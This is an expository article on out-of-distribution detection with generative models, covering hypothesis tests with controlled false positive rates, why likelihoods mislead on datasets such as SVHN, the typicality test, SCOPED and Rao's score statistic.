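# Out-of-distribution detection with generative models and controlled false positive rates

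## Testing whether an input resembles the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Most such models return an answer for any input of the right format, even if it is unlike the training data. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a network trained on certain types of skin lesion that later, in a clinic, receives pictures of a different skin condition or of no lesion at all. The concern is older than deep learning. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors in industrial neural networks, and tested a procedure for measuring novelty on the problem of monitoring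 oil flow in pipelines.

One way to test whether an input resembles the training data is to use a generative model, which models the distribution of that data. The model gives, exactly or approximately, either the likelihood of an input or the gradient of its log density, and either can be used to build a statistical test with a known false alarm rate. A detector's success at catching out-of-distribution inputs means little without that rate, because a detector that flags every input would catch them all.

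In a standard case from this literature, researchers train a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of subjects such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks, then give it an image from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each image in either collection consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model can process both. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) remarks that a person would be very unlikely to confuse the two sets. The difficulty is computing a number that separates them as reliably.

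### The hypothesis test

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, argue for treating the problem as a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input $x$ comes from the training distribution $P_{\text{in}}$, in which case $x$ is an inlier. The alternative is that $x$ comes from some other distribution, the out-distribution, which the null hypothesis does not describe.

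To run the test one needs a detection statistic $T(x)$, a number that is larger when the input looks less like the training data, and a threshold $\tau$. The detector flags $x$ as OOD when $T(x)$ reaches $\tau$. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of inliers that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = \Pr_{X \sim P_{\text{in}}}\big(T(X) \ge \tau\big).$$

Statisticians call this the type I error rate. Since the values of $T$ have no natural scale, it helps to convert them into p-values. The p-value of $x$ is the probability that an inlier gives a statistic at least as large as the one observed:

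$$p(x) = \Pr_{X \sim P_{\text{in}}}\big(T(X) \ge T(x)\big).$$

Suppose the house-number image has a statistic of 7.2, and 1.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs have a statistic at least that high. The image's p-value is then 0.012, so a detector that flags everything with a p-value of at most 0.05 would flag it, but one with a limit of 0.01 would not. If $T$ has a continuous distribution, the p-values of inliers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) explains. Flagging inputs with $p(x) \le \alpha$ therefore gives a false positive rate of exactly $\alpha$. In practice, the distribution of $T$ under $P_{\text{in}}$ is unknown, so the detector uses an estimate from a calibration set of in-distribution data kept out of training. Errors in that estimate carry over to the p-value.

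A p-value of 0.012 does not mean that the image has a 1.2% chance of being an inlier. That chance also depends on how often OOD inputs arrive and what values of $T$ they tend to have. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of inliers among the flagged inputs, depends on the same two things, so it differs from the false positive rate.

The test's other property is its power, the share of OOD inputs that it flags at a given FPR. Lowering $\alpha$ can reduce the power but never increase it. Unlike the FPR, power also depends on the out-distribution. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured this with two published detectors, both built on classifiers of CIFAR-10 images. With the threshold set so that 5% of CIFAR-10 images were wrongly flagged, the detector ODIN missed 4.30% of images from tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects), 11.40% from LSUN (photographs of scenes) and 50.92%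 from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The detector SNGP missed 14.11%, 5.02% and 4.95%, respectively. ODIN was therefore better than SNGP on tiny ImageNet but much worse on SVHN, at the same FPR. An input that the test accepts may still be OOD, because the test may have little power against the distribution it came from.

### What the generative models provide

Common families of generative models differ in what they can provide for $T$. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ treats an image as a sequence and predicts each element from the ones before it. The network computes the exact likelihood of the image by multiplying these predicted probabilities, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$.

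A normalizing flow such as Glow also has an exact likelihood. It learns an invertible mapping $f$ from images to a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian with density $p_Z$, and the change-of-variables formula gives

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant accounts for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space around $x$, and designers of flows choose architectures for which it can be computed efficiently.

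Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate an image $x$ from a vector $z$ of unobserved variables. The likelihood is an integral over every possible $z$, $\int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. Evaluating this integral for a neural network takes too much computation, so training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood instead. In the experiments of Bergamin and colleagues, PixelCNN++ and Glow give exact likelihoods, while their hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of unobserved variables, gives only the bound.

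Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that adds Gaussian noise to the data in stages. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) describes the network as approximating $\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of the data at stage $t$ of the noising. This gradient, called the diffusion score, points in the direction in which a small change to the pixels would raise the log density fastest. Statisticians have long used "score" for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and the score statistic in OOD detection comes from that older usage. A diffusion model can also give a lower bound on the likelihood. Generative adversarial networks provide neither a diffusion score nor such a bound, and Nalisnick and colleagues leave them out because their likelihood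 is difficult even to approximate.

The simplest detection rule uses the statistic $T(x) = -\log p(x)$ and flags every input whose log-likelihood falls below a threshold. Bergamin and colleagues trace the rule to Bishop's 1994 paper, and Nalisnick and colleagues find it in several other works of the 1990s. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test against a known out-distribution with density $q$ flags the inputs for which $q(x)/p(x)$ is largest. If $q$ is constant, these are the inputs with the lowest likelihood, so Bishop's rule is optimal against OOD inputs spread evenly over the space of all images. Images of house numbers are not spread evenly, and a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns them higher likelihoods than its own training photographs. The rule therefore has little power to detect them, but its false positive rate is still controlled, since a threshold that 5% of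 held-out photographs fall below flags about 5% of new photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues test whether an input came from the *model's* distribution $p_\theta$, and Bergamin and colleagues also consider the hypothesis that it came from the distribution of the real data. The two hypotheses differ because no trained model matches the data perfectly. However, both groups compute their p-values or thresholds from real held-out data, so the false positive rate refers to real inliers. A badly fitted model makes a weaker detector, but its errors do not by themselves raise the false positive rate.

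### Detection without labels or OOD examples

This procedure requires no class labels, because the generative model learns from the images alone and the calibration set consists of more images from the same source. It also requires no examples of OOD inputs, because the null hypothesis concerns only inliers.

Detectors built on classifiers usually need labelled training data. A common design fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest class. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, observe that a classifier may confidently assign an input to the nearest class even when the input is far from every class. During training, they generate artificial outliers in the classifier's feature space and teach the network to separate them from the labelled data. The gain depends on how well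 the artificial outliers resemble real ones, and they criticise an earlier method for drawing its outliers from too simple a distribution.

Barkley and colleagues grant that labels and further training can improve detection, but point out that labels are often missing, especially for language models that learn from unlabelled text and receive open-ended requests. A label-free method may still rely on knowledge of the out-distribution. Some generative detectors compare the model's likelihood with that of a second, "background" model, and Bergamin and colleagues object that choosing how to build the background model requires knowledge of the OOD data. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level of their diffusion-based detector by how well it separated SVHN from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and both datasets also appear in their evaluation. They kept that level fixed for every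 other task, which is much milder tuning than adjusting the detector to each out-distribution.

### Measuring a detector

To measure power, researchers need OOD inputs, which they usually take from a second dataset. Bergamin and colleagues use three pairs of datasets that have proved hard for generative models. The first has FashionMNIST (grey images of clothing) as the training data and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the OOD data. The other two have CIFAR-10 as the training data, with either SVHN or CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs showing other kinds of object, as the OOD data. Researchers call the CIFAR-100 task "near-OOD", because the two distributions are so alike, and the SVHN task "far-OOD". Barkley and colleagues still used both CIFAR-10 pairs in 2026, along with harder near-OOD tasks drawn from larger photographs.

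The usual summary of performance on such a pair is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of inliers flagged as the threshold $\tau$ moves across its whole range. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input has a larger detection statistic than a random inlier, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If there are no ties, the AUROC is also one minus the average p-value of the OOD inputs, a relation that *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) states in terms of ranks.

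Detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of OOD inputs at a given false positive rate. An AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to an average p-value of 0.1 for OOD inputs. If every OOD input has a p-value of exactly 0.1, a test at level 0.05 catches none of them. If nine in ten have a p-value near 0 and the tenth has one near 1, the same test catches 90%. ODIN's results on SVHN fall between these extremes. Its AUROC was 0.899, but at a 5% false positive rate it missed 50.92% of the SVHN images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried a threshold tuned on CIFAR-100, at which the same detector missed only 17.00% of the SVHN images but flagged 19.56% of the inliers.

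Even an AUROC of 1 guarantees only that some threshold separates the two test sets. Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset, but a deployed system must use one chosen without knowing which inputs it will receive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold on inliers, or on a separate set of OOD data, and keeping it for every out-distribution in the evaluation. A hypothesis test at a fixed level already uses the same threshold for every out-distribution.

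### Two meanings of "false positive"

Along with the AUROC, papers usually report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, written "FPR at 95% TPR" or FPR95. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive, and papers differ on this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) counts OOD inputs as positive, just as a medical test counts disease as positive. Much of the field counts inliers as positive, including the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), which uses a generative detector. The table applies both conventions to ODIN's error rates at the 5% threshold, scaled to 10,000 images from each dataset.

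| Input | Decision | Images | Name if OOD is positive | Name if inliers are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (inlier) | flagged | 500 | false positive | false negative |
| CIFAR-10 (inlier) | accepted | 9,500 | true negative | true positive |
| SVHN (OOD) | flagged | 4,908 | true positive | true negative |
| SVHN (OOD) | accepted | 5,092 | false negative | false positive |

With OOD inputs as the positive class, the false positive rate is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%, and the power is 49.08%. A calibration set can control this false positive rate. With inliers as the positive class, the true positive rate is 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%, and the "FPR at 95% TPR" is 5,092 out of 10,000, or 50.92%. This last figure is the share of OOD inputs accepted, which equals one minus the power of the test at level 0.05. It doesn't show that a detector controls its false alarm rate on new data,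 because the evaluation fixes the false alarm rate at 5% before computing the figure.

Novello and colleagues define FPR95 differently, which requires a different threshold. They lower $\tau$ until the detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs, then measure the share of inliers it also flags. For ODIN on SVHN, this share must be at least 19.56%, since the detector still missed 17% of the SVHN images when it flagged that many inliers. Anyone comparing FPR95 values across papers therefore needs to know which class each paper counts as positive, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers never state it.

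## Why high likelihood misleads, and the typicality test

Flagging low-likelihood inputs fails to detect SVHN house numbers when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, because the house numbers have higher likelihood than the photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on one image dataset and computed the likelihood of another. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, held-out CIFAR-10 images average 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images average 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number is roughly $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph.

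Glow also gave the OOD images higher likelihoods when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST (2.958 bits per dimension for FashionMNIST against 1.833 for MNIST), and when trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. PixelCNN and a VAE did the same on the FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 pairs. Images of a single colour had a higher likelihood than any of these datasets, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 persisted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the same failure.

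Diffusion models have the problem too. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lists results from an earlier comparison in which the plain diffusion likelihood has an AUROC of 0.091 with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN as the OOD data. This means a random house number from SVHN has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 91% of the time. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC is 0.990. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would fix the first case but ruin the second. To work on both, a detector has to flag likelihoods that are either unusually high or unusually low.

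### The typical set

Information theory supplies a way to define "unusual". The entropy of a density $p$ is the average negative log-likelihood of its own samples, $H(p) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p}[-\log p(X)]$. For a tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, the typical set contains every sequence of $N$ inputs whose average negative log-likelihood lies within $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

$$\left| H(p) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log p(x_i) \right| \le \epsilon.$$

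By the law of large numbers, the average negative log-likelihood of $N$ independent draws from $p$ converges to $H(p)$ as $N$ grows, so the typical set has probability above $1 - \epsilon$ once $N is large enough. A single high-dimensional input can behave like a long sequence of draws, because its log-likelihood may be a sum of many independent terms, one for each dimension.

A standard Gaussian in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, shows how far the typical set can lie from the point of highest density. Its log-likelihood is

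$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

For a random draw, $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, so it has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The standard deviation of the log-likelihood is half that of $\|x\|^2$, or $\sqrt{2d}/2 = \sqrt{d/2} \approx 39.2$ nats (the unit of natural logarithms). At the origin $\|x\|^2 = 0$, so the log-likelihood there exceeds the average by $d/2 = 1{,}536$ nats, or about 39 standard deviations. The origin has the highest density of any point, but a random draw would practically never land near it.

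This happens because the density at distance $r$ from the origin falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as $r^{d-1}$. Their product peaks near $r = \sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$, and more than 99% of draws lie within 2 units of that radius. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. Its samples look like noise and never like the grey image.

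An OOD input can have an unusually high likelihood without being near the origin. Suppose the OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean but a variance of 0.9 in every dimension. Their average log-likelihood under the original model is $0.05 \times 3{,}072 \approx 154$ nats above that of the inliers, or almost four standard deviations. A test that flags only low likelihoods would accept nearly all of these OOD inputs.

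### The typicality test step by step

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test for batches of $M$ inputs from one source, where $M$ may be 1. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the average log-likelihood of the training images. Its negative, $\hat{H}$, serves as the estimate of the entropy.
2. From held-out in-distribution images, draw $K$ batches of $M$ images with replacement. Statisticians call this resampling the bootstrap.
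3. For each batch, compute the absolute deviation
$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left| -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right|.$$
4. Set the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of the $K$ deviations.
5. Compute the same deviation for the new batch and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

When $M = 1$, the deviation is the typicality statistic of a single input. The first four steps happen before deployment, so almost all of the computation at test time goes into the likelihoods.

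Estimating the entropy from samples that the model generates would follow the theory more literally. The authors tried this and found that it usually worked no better than using training images, and sometimes much worse. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged every batch of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters, when the estimate came from training images, but none when it came from generated samples. The log-likelihoods were more spread out on generated samples than on training images.

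They used $K = 50$ and batches of 2, 10 and 25 images. They set the threshold on 5,000 held-out images, measured the false positive rate on another 5,000, and repeated this ten times with different splits. Fifty batches are few for estimating a 0.99 quantile, because the estimate depends on the largest one or two deviations. A new in-distribution batch exceeds even the largest of 50 comparable deviations about once in 51 trials, which suggests a false positive rate nearer 2% than the intended 1%. The measured rates ranged from 0% to 5%.

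The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged.

| Model and training data | OOD data | $M = 2$ | $M = 10$ | $M = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
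| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test detects both SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model and CIFAR-10 under the SVHN model, whereas no one-sided rule on the likelihood detects both. The bootstrap contributes little to this result. An ordinary t-test comparing the average log-likelihood of the batch with that of the training data flagged 44% of the SVHN batches of two under the CIFAR-10 model and all of the larger ones. Both tests work because they flag averages that are too high as well as too low.

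### Why single inputs are harder than batches

Log-likelihoods vary widely among inliers, so a single inlier and a single OOD input can have similar log-likelihoods even when the averages for the two groups differ. Averaging over $M$ independent inputs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$ without changing the difference between the group averages. This explains how the test can flag 14% of MNIST batches of two but every batch of ten.

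A deployed system often cannot use this gain, because its inputs may arrive one at a time, and a batch that mixes a few OOD inputs with many inliers can have an ordinary average. *LACToS* (Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the 2019 test performs poorly on single samples. Its method finds unusual regions within an image, such as a tumour in a scan, and takes its sequence of observations from the pixels. It divides the image into small patches of similar colour, about 25 pixels each in one example, and compares each patch with versions of it that a diffusion model generates. The comparison assumes that the pixels in a patch are independent draws from one distribution, given the rest of the image. This strong assumption becomes less plausible as the patches grow.

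Larger batches don't help if the OOD data and the inliers have the same average log-likelihood. As $M$ grows, the deviation converges to the distance between the two averages, which leaves the test nothing to detect if that distance is zero. This happens with NotMNIST under PixelCNN, where the two distributions of likelihoods overlap almost perfectly. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had a smaller deviation than held-out CelebA images, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images and accept the CelebA ones. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at $M = 150$. Bergamin and colleagues show that the typicality statistic is a special case of a general method for comparing two distributions, with the log-likelihood as the only feature compared. The statistic can therefore be zero for distributions that differ in every other respect.

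### Competing explanations of the failure

The Gaussian example shows that an OOD input can have a high likelihood even under a perfect model. It does not explain why house numbers in particular have one. The 2018 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues gives an answer based on variance. If the training distribution $p^*$ and the out-distribution $q$ have the same mean $x_0$, a second-order expansion of the log-likelihood around that mean gives

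$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla_x^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two distributions. Where the log density curves downward, data with a smaller variance have a higher average likelihood. The means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 are similar, but the variances of SVHN, summed over the pixels in each of the three colour channels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever values the parameters take. It also predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey will raise the likelihood, and in the experiments this happened for both datasets. The expansion is a crude approximation, as the authors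 acknowledge, but its predictions held.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure to complexity: simple images have high likelihoods whatever they show. In one of their experiments, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes, they started from random noise and simplified it in stages by averaging neighbouring pixels. The very high likelihood of constant-colour images fits the same account. To correct for complexity, they compress each image with a standard compressor and compute

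$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension. The statistic is large when the model needs many more bits to encode the image than a general-purpose compressor does.

The complexity correction works on the dataset pairs that first exposed the problem but fails on some easier ones. For a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that the correction raises the AUROC on MNIST from 0.165 to 0.932. On LSUN scenes and random noise, which the plain likelihood separates perfectly, the corrected statistic scores 0.508 and 0.490, about chance level. Diffusion models show a similar reversal. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects their likelihoods, mainly through the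 terms for low noise levels. Barkley and colleagues list results in which a complexity correction raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.091 to 0.921, but lowers it from 0.990 to 0.080 when the datasets are swapped. Complexity therefore predicts well which images will have high likelihoods, but subtracting it can discard the difference that made an OOD image detectable.

Choi and colleagues considered typicality as an explanation but came to doubt it. Glow maps images to a space in which the training data should follow a standard Gaussian, so CIFAR-10 images should lie about 55.4 units from the origin. They found average distances of between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, so even the training data was closer to the origin than expected. They also tested WAIC, the average log-likelihood over several models minus its variance across them. In a Gaussian simulation, WAIC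 was highest at the origin, which suggests that it cannot recognise atypical inputs of high density. In their experiments, however, it detected SVHN better than a test based on how far an image's distance from the origin was from the expected value.

The evidence from WAIC is weak, because Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce it with five Glow models, and *SCOPED* reports an AUROC of only 0.143 for WAIC on this pair. The evidence from distances is sounder, but it counts against measuring typicality in Glow's Gaussian space, not against testing the full likelihood. In the 2018 experiments, SVHN's higher likelihood under the standard Glow came from the volume term, which distance from the shell ignores. A test based on that distance flagged only 35% of batches of 25 SVHN images, while the test on the full likelihood flagged all of them.

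Another possibility is that the models misestimate the density of inputs unlike their training data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that this is a more plausible cause than typicality. If house numbers never occur in the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them almost no density. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that many parameter settings can explain the same training data, and that a single trained model captures only one. They accept that averaging several models does not solve the problem, and propose flagging inputs whose likelihood varies across the models.

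Nalisnick and colleagues reply to the charge of misestimation by noting that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, so SVHN must lie outside its typical set. But SVHN can lie outside the typical set even if its high likelihood is an estimation error. Imagine a perfect model of CIFAR-10 contaminated with a tiny share $w$ of a good model of SVHN. In the 2018 measurements, a good model's negative log-likelihood was 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN, a difference of about 4,300 bits per image. Even if $w$ were $2^{-4000}$, house numbers would have a higher density than photographs under the mixture. Yet the model would never generate one, and the error would have no measurable effect on the training objective.

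The explanations are compatible because low variance and low complexity describe which images receive high likelihoods, while misestimation can explain why a model gives them any density at all. A two-sided test gets its power from the difference in average log-likelihood, whether that difference reflects the true distribution or an error in the model.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) object that, even under a perfect model, the density of an input depends on the coordinates chosen to describe it. Replacing $x$ with $g(x)$, for an invertible map $g$, subtracts $\log\left|\det \partial g/\partial x\right|$ from the log density, by the change-of-variables formula that normalizing flows use. The new description contains the same information, but the subtracted term can differ from one input to another, so it can change which inputs have high densities. A change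 of units or a rotation shifts every log density by the same constant and preserves the ranking of inputs, but a nonlinear change, such as recording brightness on a logarithmic scale, can alter the ranking.

The objection also applies to typicality. Suppose we replace each coordinate of the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with its cumulative probability, a number between 0 and 1. The inputs are now uniformly distributed over a cube, and every point has a log density of 0. The average is also 0, so the typicality statistic is 0 for every input. The origin, whose log density was 39 standard deviations above the average in the old coordinates, is now the centre of the cube and looks as typical as any other point. Such a change preserves the false positive rate, because the calibration inputs undergo it too, but not the test's power to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

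In practice, researchers use pixel values rather than arbitrary coordinates, and a test that works on pixel values is useful even if it would fail in other coordinates. The objection also applies only to densities. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabeling the values doesn't change these probabilities. It still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, so the choice of coordinates cannot fully explain the failure. The argument does rule out a universal definition of an outlier based on density alone. A ratio of two densities in the same coordinates avoids the problem because the extra term cancels, but it requires a second distribution.

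### Typicality from a diffusion model's score and curvature

Computing the likelihood bound of a diffusion model is slow, taking 1,000 passes through the network in the comparison that Barkley and colleagues cite. Their SCOPED method measures typicality from the diffusion score $s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$, which the network supplies directly. The statistic is the squared length of the score divided by the curvature of the log density:

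$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{\kappa(x)}, \qquad \kappa(x) = -\operatorname{Tr}\left(\nabla_x^2 \log p(x)\right).$$

The two quantities have the same average over draws from $p$. To see this, differentiate the log density twice with respect to one coordinate:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial x_i^2} = \frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_i^2} - \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

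The average of the first term on the right is the integral of $\partial^2 p / \partial x_i^2$, which is zero if the density and its slope vanish at infinity. Summing over the coordinates and changing the sign gives $\mathbb{E}[\kappa(X)] = \mathbb{E}[\|s(X)\|^2]$.

For a standard Gaussian, $s(x) = -x$ and $\kappa(x) = d$, so $T(x) = \|x\|^2/d$. Its average is exactly 1 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/d}$, or about 0.026 in 3,072 dimensions. At the origin $T$ is 0, which is again 39 standard deviations from the average. The agreement is exact, because in this case

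$$T(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{d}\big(\log p(x) - \mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]\big),$$

so the distance of $T$ from 1 is the typicality statistic in different units.

The theory guarantees much less beyond this case. The identity makes the average numerator equal to the average denominator, but the average of their ratio is then 1 only under further conditions, such as constant curvature. Any Gaussian has constant curvature, but if its variance is very small in a few directions, those directions dominate the squared score and $T$ can vary widely among inliers. For ten equally dominant directions, the standard deviation of $T$ is about 0.45. Where the density has several peaks, the curvature between them can be zero or negative, although the paper reports that it was always large in practice. The coordinate objection also applies to the ratio, because in the uniform coordinates above, score and curvature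 are both zero and $T$ is undefined.

SCOPED therefore scores an input by how rare its value of $T$ is among in-distribution data, rather than by how far that value is from 1. It computes $T$ for in-distribution data, fits a smooth density $h$ to the values, and uses $-\log h(T(x))$ as the detection statistic. For images, it does this at two noise levels and takes the larger result. Computing the trace in $\kappa$ exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it using a random vector $v$ with independent $\pm 1$ entries, since the average of $v^\top A v$ is the trace of $A$. Each noise level then requires one pass through the network and one further operation that takes a similar amount of computation.

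The image experiments depart further from the theory. They use a single diffusion model trained on CelebA, whether the inliers are faces, CIFAR-10 photographs or house numbers. The identity holds for draws from the distribution whose score the network has learned, so it does not predict a value near 1 for the other datasets. Barkley and colleagues (2026) also needed a correction to the sign of the statistic to get stable results on images. In an experiment with simulated robots, where the model's training data and the inliers came from the same task, the inlier values clustered near 1, and data from a different task gave higher and more scattered values. Barkley and colleagues say that $T$ need not equal 1 for non-Gaussian data, and they base the method on the observation that inliers give consistent values and OOD inputs deviate from them.

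## The score statistic: testing with the gradient of the likelihood

A trained generative model also provides the gradient of an input's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the input's likelihood fastest. Training ends near a point where the gradients of the training images cancel out, so adding one more image of the same kind to the training set should change the parameters only slightly, while adding an image of another kind may change them a lot. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, compare this with linear regression, where adding an outlier moves the fitted line much more than adding an ordinary point. In 1948, the statistician C. R. Rao published a test of whether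 such a gradient is larger than sampling noise would explain.

### Rao's test

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the trained model and $g(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ the gradient at $\theta = \theta_0$. Under the null hypothesis, $x$ comes from $p_{\theta_0}$. Under the alternative, it comes from the same family of models with other parameter values. If the null hypothesis is true, the gradient averages to zero:

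$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)] = \int p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\,dx = \nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x)\,dx = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Single inliers still have gradients other than zero. The Fisher information matrix describes how these gradients vary, and because their mean is zero it is also their covariance matrix:

$$I(\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[g(X)\,g(X)^\top\big].$$

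The score statistic is the squared length of the gradient, after scaling by the inverse of this matrix:

$$S(x) = g(x)^\top I(\theta_0)^{-1} g(x).$$

The scaling compares the gradient in each direction with its usual variation in that direction. For a batch of inputs, the sum of their gradients replaces $g(x)$. For example, for a Gaussian with unknown mean $\mu$ and known standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient for a single input is $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$ and the Fisher information is $1/\sigma^2$. The statistic is $((x-\mu)/\sigma)^2$, the squared number of standard deviations between $x$ and the mean.

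For a model with $P$ parameters, the average of $S$ over draws from the model is exactly $P$. Rao showed that $S$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $P$ degrees of freedom when the sample is large. Here the sample is a single image, and a deep network has far more parameters than an image has pixels, so this approximation cannot be trusted to give p-values. Bergamin and colleagues instead compute the p-values from held-out images, as they do for typicality.

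### Tests that refit the model

Three other classical tests address the same hypothesis. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the new input and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that maximise it. The statistics are:

- likelihood ratio: $2\big(\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta_0)\big)$
- Wald: $(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^\top I(\hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0)$
- gradient: $\nabla \ell(\theta_0)^\top (\hat\theta - \theta_0)$

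All three require $\hat\theta$, so a detector would have to fit a deep network to every new image. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate $\hat\theta$ for the Wald and gradient tests with a few optimisation steps from $\theta_0$, but the updates were very unstable. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) reduced the computation by refitting only the encoder of a VAE, the part that maps an image to its unobserved variables. Their method, likelihood regret, is therefore limited to VAEs.

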